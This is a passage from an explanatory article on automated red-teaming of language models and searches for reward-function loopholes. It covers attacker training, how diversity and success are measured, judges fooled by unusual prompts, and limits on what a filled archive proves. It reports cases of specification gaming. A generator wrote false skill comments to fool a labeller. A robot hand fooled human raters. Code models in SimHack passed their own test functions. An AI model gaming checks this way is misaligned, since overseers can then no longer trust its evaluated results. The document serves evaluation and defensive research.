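In this comparison, the curiosity bonus barely improved on reward alone, but the researchers who ran it were testing a rival method. The target model trained with Active Attacks kept its scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, though those tests don't measure whether it also began refusing harmless requests.

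Active Attacks automates patching and retraining. It also resembles RAID's reward masking, but it needs no rule for deciding which strategies are alike, because the target's training determines how widely each refusal applies. However, nobody knows exactly what has been blocked. If learning to refuse one kind of fraud also makes the target refuse another, the attacker may never find the second kind, even though it would have worked on the original model. A tester would then have an incomplete list of the original model's weaknesses.

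The method would also work on a learned reward model, which developers can retrain between rounds, as in the Adv-RM experiments. It would need adapting for a hand-written reward function, because someone has to write each patch.

### Does training narrow the attacker's range?

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how an attacker's variety changes over time. The experiment trained an attacker and a target in turns. The attacker got a reward only for success, and the target learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. After each update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests, and the program measured how far apart the prompts for the same request were, using embeddings. The share of variety that remained was

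retention = (total average distance after training) / (total average distance before training),

where the totals run over the requests.

By the final check, the attacker's variety had fallen to 63, 61 and 63 percent of its starting level in the three runs. Meanwhile, the share of requests for which the first prompt worked on the original target rose from 0–4 percent to 58–85 percent. In two of the runs, variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level, so a tester who checked only early on would have missed the later decline.

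Part of the decline in variety comes from the prompts getting longer. They grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and two long prompts tend to have closer embeddings than two short ones, even before training. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the three runs had kept 68 to 72 percent of their variety, which still suggests narrowing, but less than the overall decline implies.

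The measure also includes prompts that failed. Across the three runs, only 20 of the 624 test prompts worked before training, so most of the initial variety was among failures. An automatic labeller sorted the successful prompts into seven strategy families. The largest family had 65 percent of those 20 successes and 63 percent of the 5,616 successes late in training, although it was a different family by then. A tester interested only in prompts that work may therefore have lost very little variety. The runs also differed a lot. At the end, one had 79 percent of its successes in a single family, while another had no family above 32 percent.

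Tava acknowledges the limits of the experiment. It covers one attacker and one target, and the decision to stop came after the measurements had dropped below the chosen threshold. It also lacks a comparison with a fixed target, so the cause could be the reward, the changing target or both.

An NVIDIA study, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), found much less narrowing. The researchers trained an attacker on a wide range of goals, including some, such as generating malware, that ordinary safety classifiers handle poorly. Its success rate on the kinds of goals it had trained on rose from 34 to 85 percent. On average, the untrained model's successful prompts were only slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. The more successful trained attackers also tended to produce more varied prompts.

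The training data may explain the difference. Padmakumar and colleagues gave their attacker about 36,000 different instructions, each with a specific example of the goal and a suggested way to disguise it. Much of the variety therefore came from the instructions, which the attacker only had to follow. Tava gave no suggestions about strategy and used the same 96 requests throughout each run. Varied instructions may be an easy way to keep a program trained to find exploits from repeating itself, though neither experiment tests this directly.

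When Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for variety, some attackers produced more varied attacks and were more successful on new kinds of goals. In other runs, training collapsed and left very poor attackers.

The search can also narrow when the attacker isn't trained. Shelar and Desell left their prompt-writing model unchanged and only selected among its prompts, but the best 50 still became more alike. Any search that keeps building on its best results seems prone to this.

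### Why the numbers can't be ranked

These projects use at least five measures of diversity, and a search can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What it compares | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Words and phrases that prompts share | Counts a paraphrase as different |
| Embedding distance | Meaning, as a language model represents it | Changes with the length of the prompts |
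| Categorical distance | The risk category of each prompt | Ignores how the attack works |
| Coverage and QD score | Filled cells, and the scores in them | Depend on the grid and on who labels the cells |
| Number of species | Groups of similar prompts | Depends on the rule for grouping them |

Yun and colleagues introduced categorical distance after noticing that prompts with widely spaced embeddings often fell into the same risk category. Two prompts have a distance of 0 if their categories match and 1 if they don't, so the average distance is the share of pairs with different categories. The average is about 0.9 for a large set of prompts spread evenly over ten categories, and 0 for a set in which every prompt asks for a stranger's address in different words.

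Diversity scores are not always comparable, even when they use the same measure. RainbowPlus reports a score of about 0.84, calculated as 1 minus self-BLEU, and counts only single words. Two prompts usually share more single words than longer phrases, so a version that also counted phrases would probably give the same prompts a higher score.

Attack success rates are just as hard to compare, partly because papers calculate them over different sets of prompts. Rainbow Teaming reports the share of its final archive that works, after discarding thousands of weaker prompts. RainbowPlus counts the prompts that had already passed its judge's threshold. A trained attacker's rate usually covers every prompt it writes, including failures. A method could therefore have a much lower rate than Rainbow Teaming and still find more working prompts for the same effort.

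Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. If a prompt draws a harmful reply 30 percent of the time, independently on each try, at least one of four replies will be harmful 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The transfer rates in the table are based on four replies per prompt. In Tava's experiment, the attackers succeeded on 58 to 81 percent of the requests with their first prompt after the last update, and on every request with at least one of eight prompts.

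The choice of judge can make an even larger difference to the measured success rate. Samvelyan and colleagues tested 1,000 Rainbow Teaming prompts aimed at 100 specific harmful requests from a public benchmark. The benchmark's classifier counted 8 of the prompts as successful, and Llama Guard counted 66. Under both classifiers, Rainbow Teaming beat PAIR, which uses a language model to refine prompts for one request at a time, when both methods used the same model to write prompts.

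Rainbow Teaming's success rate was much lower when all of these choices changed at once. Its developers reported about 92 percent against Llama 3 8B, while Dang and colleagues got at most 47 percent against Llama 3.1 8B and at most 14 percent against Google's Gemma 2 9B. Dang and colleagues used different targets, a different judge, starting prompts from public datasets, half as many rounds, and a mutator with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Any of these differences could account for much of the drop.

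A fair comparison would give every method the same target, judge and number of queries, and would count distinct successful attacks with a measure that none of the methods had optimised. The cross-attack test in *Active Attacks* measures whether one method's prompts still work on a target trained to refuse the other's, so it needs a judge but no definition of diversity. The same test could compare two searches for exploits of a learned reward model, by repairing one copy of the model with each search's exploits and then trying the other search's exploits on that copy.

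## Can the search fool its own judge or its own measure of diversity?

A quality-diversity search selects candidates by measuring how well each one scores and how it differs from the others. The search will collect certain harmless replies if the judge overrates them, and trivial variations if the descriptor counts them as new kinds of behaviour. In either case, coverage and QD score can rise without the tester learning anything new.

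### Puzzles with false labels

*ACES* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) used a MAP-Elites-style archive to collect programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a short test program and a solution that must pass it. The archive sorts puzzles by which of ten skills they require, such as recursion or string manipulation, with one cell for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations.

A language model, the generator, writes a puzzle for a target combination of skills. A program runs the puzzle's solution to check that it passes the puzzle's test. Another language-model prompt, the labeller, then labels the puzzle with the skills needed to solve it, and these labels determine the puzzle's cell.

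In one experiment, the archive started with only three puzzles. The generator began to put a comment at the top of its code listing skills the puzzle supposedly required, such as tree traversal, although the code was a simple script unrelated to them. The labeller repeated those skills. Most of the cells filled up, and the archive appeared to hold a wide range of sophisticated puzzles.

The labels were false, but the code ran and the solutions passed their tests, so the quality check had nothing to reject. In the extreme case, 1,024 copies of one trivial puzzle could fill the whole archive if each copy's comment listed a different set of skills. Coverage would be 100 percent, but correct labels would put every copy in the same cell, for a coverage of about 0.1 percent.

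The generator could do this without intending to deceive. Pourcel and colleagues didn't train it during the search. In the prompts they published, each example comes with a list of its skills, and the instructions ask for new puzzles with exactly the target skills. If the earlier prompts were similar, copying the target skills into a comment was an easy way to continue the pattern. A mislabelled puzzle that reached an empty cell could then serve as an example in later prompts. The small starting archive probably made the problem worse, since it contained few genuine examples of most skills.

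The fix was to hide the generator's claims from the labeller. One of the published prompts has a model describe a finished puzzle from its code and does not mention the target skills.

### Animated flowers in Pokémon

A measure of difference can fail in the same way without any language model. Peter Whidden wanted a reinforcement-learning agent to explore Pokémon Red, so he rewarded it for reaching new screens. His program shrank each screen image and compared it with the stored ones. If none was close enough, the program stored the new image and rewarded the agent. Novelty search measures newness in a similar way, although Whidden was training one agent rather than filling an archive.

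The agent first left the starting room and went outdoors, as intended. It then stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked about. These movements kept producing screens that the program hadn't stored, so the agent could earn reward more easily by standing there than by walking to the next town.

Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new. The agent then explored the rest of the map. The fix works as long as the animations change the picture less than a new place does. As a hypothetical example, if the flowers change up to 5 percent of the picture and a new street changes 60 percent, any threshold between the two works. But if picking up a key changes only 2 percent, a threshold high enough to exclude the flowers will also exclude the key.

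### One exploit in many cells, or many in one

In both cases, the search favoured candidates that the measurement got wrong. A descriptor can also mislead a tester when the search doesn't favour such errors, because it may record something other than the difference that matters. It may then split one exploit across many cells or put several exploits in the same cell.

Suppose the designer sorts the tidying robot's behaviour by how many items it lifts: none, 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 or all 10. Coverage is the share of these five cells in which the elite scores more than 6, the score for proper tidying. The table shows two possible searches.

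| What the search found | Loopholes | Cells with an exploit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the camera to the wall, then lifts any number of items | 1 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Turns the camera, uses the sofa or uses the curtain, lifting nothing | 3 | 1 of 5 | 20% |

In the first search, the robot scores 10 whatever it does after turning the camera, so adding pointless lifting puts the same exploit in every cell. In the second, none of the three exploits involves lifting, so they compete for one cell and only the camera exploit survives. The second search found more exploits, but its coverage is a fifth of the first's.

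Splitting can also remove other exploits from the archive. A robot that fills the cupboard with seven items scores 7 and is stored in the cell for 7–9. A robot that turns the camera and then lifts seven items scores 10 and replaces the first robot in that cell. The archive may then have 100 percent coverage but contain no exploit that still works once the designer bolts the camera down.

*ACES* contains milder examples of mismatch. One of its puzzles asks for a word that begins some word in a list, and the solution just returns the second word on the list. A labeller could reasonably call this string manipulation because the test compares strings, although the solution doesn't need to. Pourcel and colleagues found that their searches often moved the work from the solution into the test in this way. They also labelled 60 puzzles by hand and found that the labeller sometimes missed skills,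 notably geometry and queues. If it misses geometry, two puzzles that differ only in that skill end up in the same cell.

Mismatch and gaming are hard to separate once a search is running, because the search can exploit a mismatch. Without its wording filter, for example, Rainbow Teaming spread effective prompts across many cells. One way to tell them apart is to hand-label random samples from before selection begins and from later in the search. If the automatic labeller is equally inaccurate on both, the descriptor needs changing. If it becomes less accurate as the search continues, selection is probably favouring its errors, and the labeller needs protection as well.

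### A judge that fell for the attacks

Rainbow Teaming had a similar problem with its first judge of quality, a classifier that estimated the probability that a reply was unsafe. The search kept the prompt with the highest estimate in each cell. Samvelyan recalls that the mutations produced prompts so unusual that they confused both the target model and the classifier. The classifier began to mark safe replies as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work.

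A judge can be right nearly all the time and still cause this, because the search tries many candidates and keeps the highest scores. Suppose the judge gives the top score of 1 to one safe reply in 200. If a cell receives 500 candidates that all get safe replies, the chance that at least one scores 1 is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 percent. That false success stays in its cell for the rest of the run, even if a later prompt gets a dangerous reply.

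The developers replaced it with the judge described earlier, which compares pairs of replies. Samvelyan and colleagues compared this version of the search with one that used Llama Guard's scores. The score-based version scored higher with Llama Guard but lower with GPT-4, which hadn't guided the search. It also reached Llama Guard's maximum score quickly and then made few changes to its archive, while the version that compared pairs kept replacing prompts.

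The test doesn't show that the improvement came from comparing replies, because the judge that compared them was also a different model, Llama 2 70B, and voted several times on each pair. Also, if both replies are harmless, one may still win and keep its prompt in the archive, so the tester needs to check separately whether the final prompts work.

### Hiding the candidate's claims

Withholding comments from the labeller removes the easiest way to get a false label, but the code itself can still be misleading. The generator could include a function that searches a tree and never call it, or give a trivial function an impressive name. A labeller that reads the code without running it may still count tree traversal as a required skill.

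Rainbow Teaming's comparison judge sees the replies but not the prompts, so a strange prompt can affect it only through the reply, for instance by getting the target model to repeat misleading text. Hiding the prompt also removes context. For example, "Yes, that dose is safe" could be good or dangerous advice, depending on the question.

### Keeping a second judge out of the search

GPT-4 exposed the problem with Llama Guard's scores because the search hadn't optimised against GPT-4. But a second judge also makes mistakes. On 100 test cases, GPT-4 counted 66 percent as unsafe, Llama Guard 77 percent and people 70 percent on average. The two models agreed in 79 percent of cases, which implies that about 61 percent of cases were unsafe according to both. Requiring both to agree would probably remove some false successes, but would also discard some attacks that people consider real.

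A second judge also won't help if it has the same weakness as the first, which is quite likely if the two models learned from similar data. And it stops being independent if the tester keeps adjusting the search until the second judge's scores improve, because the adjustments then select for that judge's mistakes too.

The same approach works for diversity. Pourcel and colleagues compared their method, *ACES*, which sorted puzzles by skills, with one that sorted them by embeddings. The embedding method produced fairly varied puzzles according to the embedding model it used, but less varied ones according to two other models. *ACES* scored highest on those two. Since neither model had guided the search, these scores are better evidence of real variety than the number of cells *ACES* filled.

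Variety may not be useful for a given purpose, even when several measures confirm it. When *ACES* trained a small language model on each collection of puzzles, the least varied collection gave the best results on a standard set of test puzzles. That collection came from a method that imitated examples from the same public dataset as the test, and *ACES* wasn't designed to improve that test score. Still, a tester who wants varied exploits to repair a reward model should measure both the variety and how well the repair works.

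### Running the candidate

Running a puzzle's solution shows whether it passes the test, whatever the comments claim, but not which skills the puzzle requires. A tester could label these skills more accurately by first removing comments and unused functions, or by recording whether a supposedly recursive function calls itself when it runs. Such checks suit skills that leave a clear trace in the program. They would be much harder to write for a label like "mathematical foundations", which *ACES* also uses.

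A program that checks results can also have loopholes, as the list with a false length showed. Klissarov and colleagues found a stranger case in 2024, when they trained an agent to play the dungeon game NetHack. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and a program checked whether the Oracle was next to the agent. The agent passed this check in 40 percent of its attempts, more than any earlier method, by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. In the game, hallucinating makes every monster keep changing its appearance, and when one next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, the check accepted it.

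Earlier training methods hadn't found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that their method explored the game more thoroughly. A stronger search may therefore exploit a check that weaker searches didn't.

### Having people review a sample

Samvelyan and colleagues also searched for prompts that get a model to write insecure code or help with a cyberattack. The automatic judge counted every prompt in the final archives as a success against all four target models, but human experts counted a smaller share as successes.

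| Target model | Automatic judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 100% | 92% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 100% | 80% |

The two models that made up the judge, Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B, were also the targets with the largest gaps. This may be a coincidence, since the experts reviewed only one run per target, but a tester can easily avoid using a model to judge its own replies.

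A small sample is usually enough to find a common error, but not a rare one. If 20 percent of the successes in an archive are false, a random sample of ten has an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 2 percent are false, the chance is 18 percent. Reviewers also disagree, as they did on some of Rainbow Teaming's replies, so more than one person should check doubtful cases.

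People can also be fooled, especially when they see only part of what happened. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people which of two video clips looked better. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A second camera angle might also have exposed the trick.

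Reviewers can spot a split exploit by comparing elites from several cells. Someone who watched the tidying robot turn the camera to the wall in all five cells would soon realise that the archive held one exploit. Merged exploits, such as the sofa and the curtain, are harder to find because the reviewer would also have to sample the log of discarded candidates, if the search has kept one.

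## What does a well-filled archive prove about a reward function?

One confirmed exploit proves that a reward function has a loophole. Fixing the exploits in most of an archive's grid does not necessarily mean that the function is nearly safe. Shihab and Afrin, who used MAP-Elites to attack process reward models, also worked out which broader conclusions an archive supports.

### Three kinds of coverage

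| Kind of coverage | A cell counts if |
|---|---|
| Visited | The search has scored at least one valid candidate in it |
| Exploit | Its elite is an exploit with a gain above a chosen threshold |
| Repaired | After retraining, no attack in it can gain more than a stated amount |

Suppose a search tries candidates in all 25 cells of a grid and finds exploits in ten. The developer then retrains the model and can prove a limit for five cells. Coverage is 100 percent if it counts cells searched, 40 percent if it counts cells with exploits, and 20 percent if it counts cells repaired with a proven limit. High coverage is a bad sign for the reward function if it counts exploits but a good sign if it counts repairs, so a figure of 40 percent means very little without the definition.

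Shihab and Afrin count a cell as repaired only if there is a limit on every attack in it, including attacks nobody has tried, so training on one exploit from the cell is not enough. A new search that finds nothing is evidence for such a limit but doesn't prove it. Sometimes the limit can be proved from the scoring rule. For example, if a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding steps can never raise it.

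### Why an empty cell isn't a safe cell

A cell with no known exploit may contain none, or the search may have missed them. Mouret and Clune point out that infinitely many solutions may belong in one cell, and a search tries only a few. If 2 percent of the edits in a cell are exploits, a search that tries 30 of them at random has a 55 percent chance of finding no exploits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that red-teamers with limited access or resources often miss flaws.

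Finding nothing is still some evidence, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains how to calculate how much. If n independent tests produce no failures, then with 95 percent confidence the failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The upper limit on how common exploits are is 0.57 percent for 520 tests and about 10 percent for the 30 edits. Neither figure limits how severe the exploits are. If only one edit in ten thousand were an exploit, an optimiser might still find it and then use it every time.

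The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but MAP-Elites produces each candidate by changing an earlier one. Kaur counts a whole adaptive search as one test, and a second test must carry nothing over from the first. By that count, if three searches find no exploit, up to 63 percent of such searches could still find one.

A search that finds no exploits is more convincing if the tester knows that the search works. Kaur recommends measuring this on a model with a known flaw. For a reward function, a tester could plant a loophole and count how often the search finds it. If the search finds it in nine runs out of ten and never reports a false exploit, one run that finds nothing on the real reward function cuts the odds of a similar loophole by a factor of ten. Real loopholes may be harder to find than planted ones, so the true factor is probably smaller.

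Testers can also estimate whether more searching is worthwhile. *STADS* (2018) compares software testing to discovering new species and uses an estimate developed by Alan Turing. The chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. For example, if 1,000 random edits reveal 12 kinds of exploit, five of them only once, the next edit has about a 0.5 percent chance of revealing a new kind. The estimate suits random edits better than MAP-Elites, which changes where it searches as it runs.

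### What repaired cells guarantee

Let the severity of a cell be the largest exploit gain that any attack in it can achieve. Suppose a developer has proved that, after a repair, severity is at most ε in a share ρ of the cells. Among the other cells, let U be the highest severity before the repair and ζ the largest increase that the repair causes, since retraining can make a model worse elsewhere. Shihab and Afrin prove three limits:

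- The worst severity is at most ε or U + ζ, whichever is larger.
- The average severity is at most ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ).
- The share of cells with severity above ε is at most 1 − ρ.

The proof starts from the assumption that every repaired cell is at or below ε. Every other cell started at or below U and rose by at most ζ, so it is at or below U + ζ. The larger of these two limits bounds the worst cell, and their average, weighted by the share of cells in each group, bounds the average over the grid. Only unrepaired cells can exceed ε, so at most 1 − ρ of the grid does.

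In an invented example, a repair reduces severity to at most 0.02 in 20 of a grid's 25 cells. The other five cells had severities of up to 0.30 before the repair, which raised none of them by more than 0.05. The worst severity is therefore at most 0.35, and at most 20 percent of cells exceed 0.02. The average is at most 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.086.

In practice nobody knows U, because a search reveals only the largest gain it found. Since scores run from 0 to 1, the developer can always use 1 in place of U + ζ. The limit on the average then rises to 0.216, and the limit on the share of bad cells stays at 20 percent. The limit on the worst cell becomes 1, which the range of scores already guarantees.

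The average also weights all cells equally, while an optimiser moves towards whatever gives the highest reward. Shihab and Afrin give a version that weights each cell by how often attacks fall in it. If 90 percent of attacks fall in the five unrepaired cells, the limit in the example rises from 0.086 to 0.317.

### Why coverage can't limit the worst cell

The worst severity does not necessarily fall in proportion to coverage. Shihab and Afrin give a counterexample in which all cells are equally severe, so repairing 96 percent of them would leave the worst severity unchanged.

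Suppose each of 25 cells has a severity of 0.3, and a developer repairs 24 of them perfectly with no side effects. Coverage is 96 percent and the average severity falls to 0.012, but the worst severity is still 0.3. It stays at 0.3 in a grid of any size as long as one cell remains unrepaired. A formula based on coverage alone therefore cannot guarantee that the worst severity has fallen.

Repairing the most severe cells first lowers the worst case, but the developer has to know which cells those are. A search's estimate of severity is least reliable in the cells where it found no exploit.

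### Measuring the distance between attacks

To limit the worst case, a developer needs to know how far untested attacks can be from tested ones, and how quickly the gain can change over that distance. Shihab and Afrin's third result uses two quantities:

- The covering radius, r, is the largest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one.
- The Lipschitz constant, L, is a limit on how much the gain can change per unit of distance.

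If every tested attack gains at most ε after the repair, then every possible attack gains at most ε + L × r. This is because every possible attack lies within distance r of a tested one, and moving that distance can add at most L × r to the gain.

In a made-up example, attacks differ only in how many words they add, from 0 to 100. Each added word changes the gain by at most 0.005, and no tested attack gains more than 0.02.

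| Lengths tested | Covering radius | Limit on every attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 words | 10 | 0.07 |
| The same five, plus five more between 40 and 60 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 | 5 | 0.045 |
| 10, 30, 50 and 70 words | 30 | 0.17 |

Five extra tests in the middle do not lower the limit, because the attacks furthest from any test are elsewhere. If the measured gains could be wrong by up to 0.01, each limit would rise by 0.01.

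Real attacks differ in many more respects than length, and the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features. When only length varied, testing five lengths was enough for a radius of 10. With ten features on the same scale, and distance defined as the largest difference in any one feature, the same radius takes 5¹⁰ tests, or nearly ten million.

A suitable distance is also hard to define because it must account for the maths problem and the meaning of the edit, as well as the edit's type and length. Even with such a distance, a developer must still find a true value for L. A small change in wording may sharply change a neural network's output, and the largest jump seen in testing is only a lower limit on the largest possible jump.

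A narrower guarantee, covering only a fixed set of texts, is easier to get. If each of 25 cells stood for one fixed wording, applying every wording to 107 problems would produce 2,675 texts. A developer could score all of them and find the exact worst gain among them without needing L.

### A test on 576 cells

Real cells differ in severity, unlike those in the counterexample, so the worst case might fall faster in practice. Shihab and Afrin tested this on a synthetic grid of 24 × 24 cells, with a few smooth peaks of high severity among many nearly harmless cells. MAP-Elites explored the grid by moving one cell at a time. At several points, they set the severity of every cell in the archive to 0.0167 and left the rest unchanged. The table gives severities as fractions of the original maximum. The last column shows what the worst severity would have been if it had fallen in proportion to coverage.

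| Candidates tried | Coverage | Worst severity left | Proportional guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 0.998 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Repairing about 150 more cells between coverages of 0.55 and 0.82 didn't reduce the worst severity. At 0.96, about 23 cells remained unrepaired, and the severity of one was still 62 percent of the original maximum. At 0.998, only one cell remained, with a severity of 15 percent of the original maximum.

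This was an easy case for the developer. Each cell had a single severity, so one visit revealed everything about it, and the repair always worked without side effects. The results had to agree with the theorem because of how Shihab and Afrin constructed the test, and they present it as a check of the accounting. It gives no evidence about whether retraining a real model would work as well. (Trying every cell once would have taken 576 candidates, far fewer than MAP-Elites needed.)

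### Why the figures for a real model aren't guarantees

Shihab and Afrin also put measurements from Qwen's process reward model into the distance formula. They set the distance between two cells at 1 if the types of edit differed, plus up to 1 more for a difference in magnitude. With L at 0.46 and an assumed gain of 0.02 for tested cells after repair, the formula gave 0.48 whether they tested 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells, because the radius stayed at 1. The result fell to 0.02 only when they tested all 25.

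They stress that neither figure is a proven limit, for five reasons:

- They gave a severity of zero to cells where the search had found no exploit.
- The value of L was the largest ratio they had observed, and the true one may be higher.
- They measured distance between cells, not between complete attacks. A radius of zero over 25 cells still leaves most possible texts untested.
- They used exploit coverage where the first theorem requires repaired coverage.
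- They had no limit on how much retraining might worsen other cells.

The assumed gain of 0.02 is also optimistic, since the largest gain left after their matched repair was roughly ten times as high.

### Exploits the search could not contain

These results apply only to attacks that belong somewhere in the grid, and they don't cover kinds of edits that the grid omits or actions that the test environment lacks.

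*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes a search with a different aim, which was to find a reward function that would help an agent learn small grid-world tasks, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. Each candidate gave the agent four artificial needs and rewarded it for relieving them. The agent could do this by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing something. Two search methods tried 240 candidates over 1,440 training runs, and the best candidates were then tested further.

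Metoyer then took the reward function chosen by one of the methods and added an action that reset all the needs to zero without penalty. Taking this action immediately gave the agent the full reward for relieving those needs. On the key-and-door task, the agents' average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. All 20 runs solved the task without the reset action, but only four did with it. The chosen reward now did worse than the task reward alone, which averaged 0.286, though with different random seeds.

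The reset action wasn't available during the search, so the search couldn't favour reward functions that resisted it. The same limit applies to an archive of exploits, although this wasn't a quality-diversity search. The experiment covers one reward function and one task, and the resets carried no penalty.

Metoyer predicted the collapse before running the test. The formula for the chosen reward implied that an immediate reset would earn a reward of 0.64, so the agent had an incentive to press it. A designer who had thought of the reset could have found the problem with a few multiplications. When a reward function is short enough to read, designers can usefully supplement a search by calculating the reward for each shortcut they can think of.

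### Would training reach these exploits?

An archive shows that high-scoring exploits exist, but a system in training may never find them. Whether it does depends partly on what the search varied. RAID's hockey exploits came from trained agents, so at least one kind of training can reach them. A program wrote the padding that fooled the process reward models, and nobody showed that a language model in training would write the same padding.

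An exploit's score does not reliably predict whether training will converge on it. An earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), tested a hand-designed reward for relieving needs, again with a reset action. An agent that failed the key-and-door task could earn at most 0.75 per episode, however often it pressed reset. An agent that knew the layout could solve the task, reset once or twice along the way, and earn at least 1.46 on every layout checked. Yet only 2 of 80 runs learned the task with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

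The agents' behaviour stayed close to random. Random pressing already collects most of the reward for relief, so the agents probably had little left to learn from. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for every run to solve the task again. The reset is a problem for the earlier suggestion that testers can ignore exploits scoring below the intended behaviour, because that rule would have removed it from the list even though it ruined the training.

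Chance and training settings matter too. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs that trained small language models to write code using a reward with a known loophole. In one version, a model could write its own test function and pass that test instead of the real ones. The paper measured the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the answers used the loophole.

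A model that used the loophole more often before training didn't always reach this point sooner. The timing varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and also between repeats with identical settings. More attempts per problem can make it happen sooner, because they give a rare exploit more chances to appear and earn reward.

Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a smaller model and used it to predict onset for a larger one. Its median prediction was off by about 11 percent on average, which was more accurate than an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. Four problem orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed onset by an average of 97 percent compared with four ordinary orders. A tester could use the simulator to decide which exploits in an archive are urgent. But it needs example training runs on the same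 problems and a program that recognises the exploit, so it can't make predictions about loopholes nobody has found.

### What a report should state

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and tests. A report on a search for exploits needs those two numbers and several more. The table combines recommendations from Kaur and from Shihab and Afrin.

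| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The descriptors, types of edit and exact wordings | They define which attacks the result covers |
| Visited, exploit and repaired coverage separately | One percentage could mean any of them |
| The number of exploits at several thresholds, with the median and largest gain | Tiny gains can inflate a count |
| The number of independent tests, and what counts as one | Related candidates add less evidence than their number implies |
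| How often the search finds a known flaw | A clean result from a weak search means little |
| Results for random edits and for trying every cell, with equal budgets | They show whether the archive helped the search |
| Results of a new search after repair, using new problems, new wordings and a type of edit left out of training | The model may have learned only the old examples |
| Changes in cells the repair did not target | Retraining can make them worse |
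| Runs in which the score reader failed | A broken reader looks like a perfect defence |

Counting related candidates as independent can make a result look much more certain than it is. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of candidates by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of candidates per problem and c is the correlation between them. The search on Qwen's model tried 45 candidates per problem, for a total of 4,815. If c were only 0.1, these would carry about as much information as 890 independent candidates.

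Shihab and Afrin avoid this by treating each problem as the unit, so their figure of 17 percent of problems has a 95 percent interval of 10 to 24 percent. A fair summary would add that the search covered only five types of edit and did not prove that any cell was safe.
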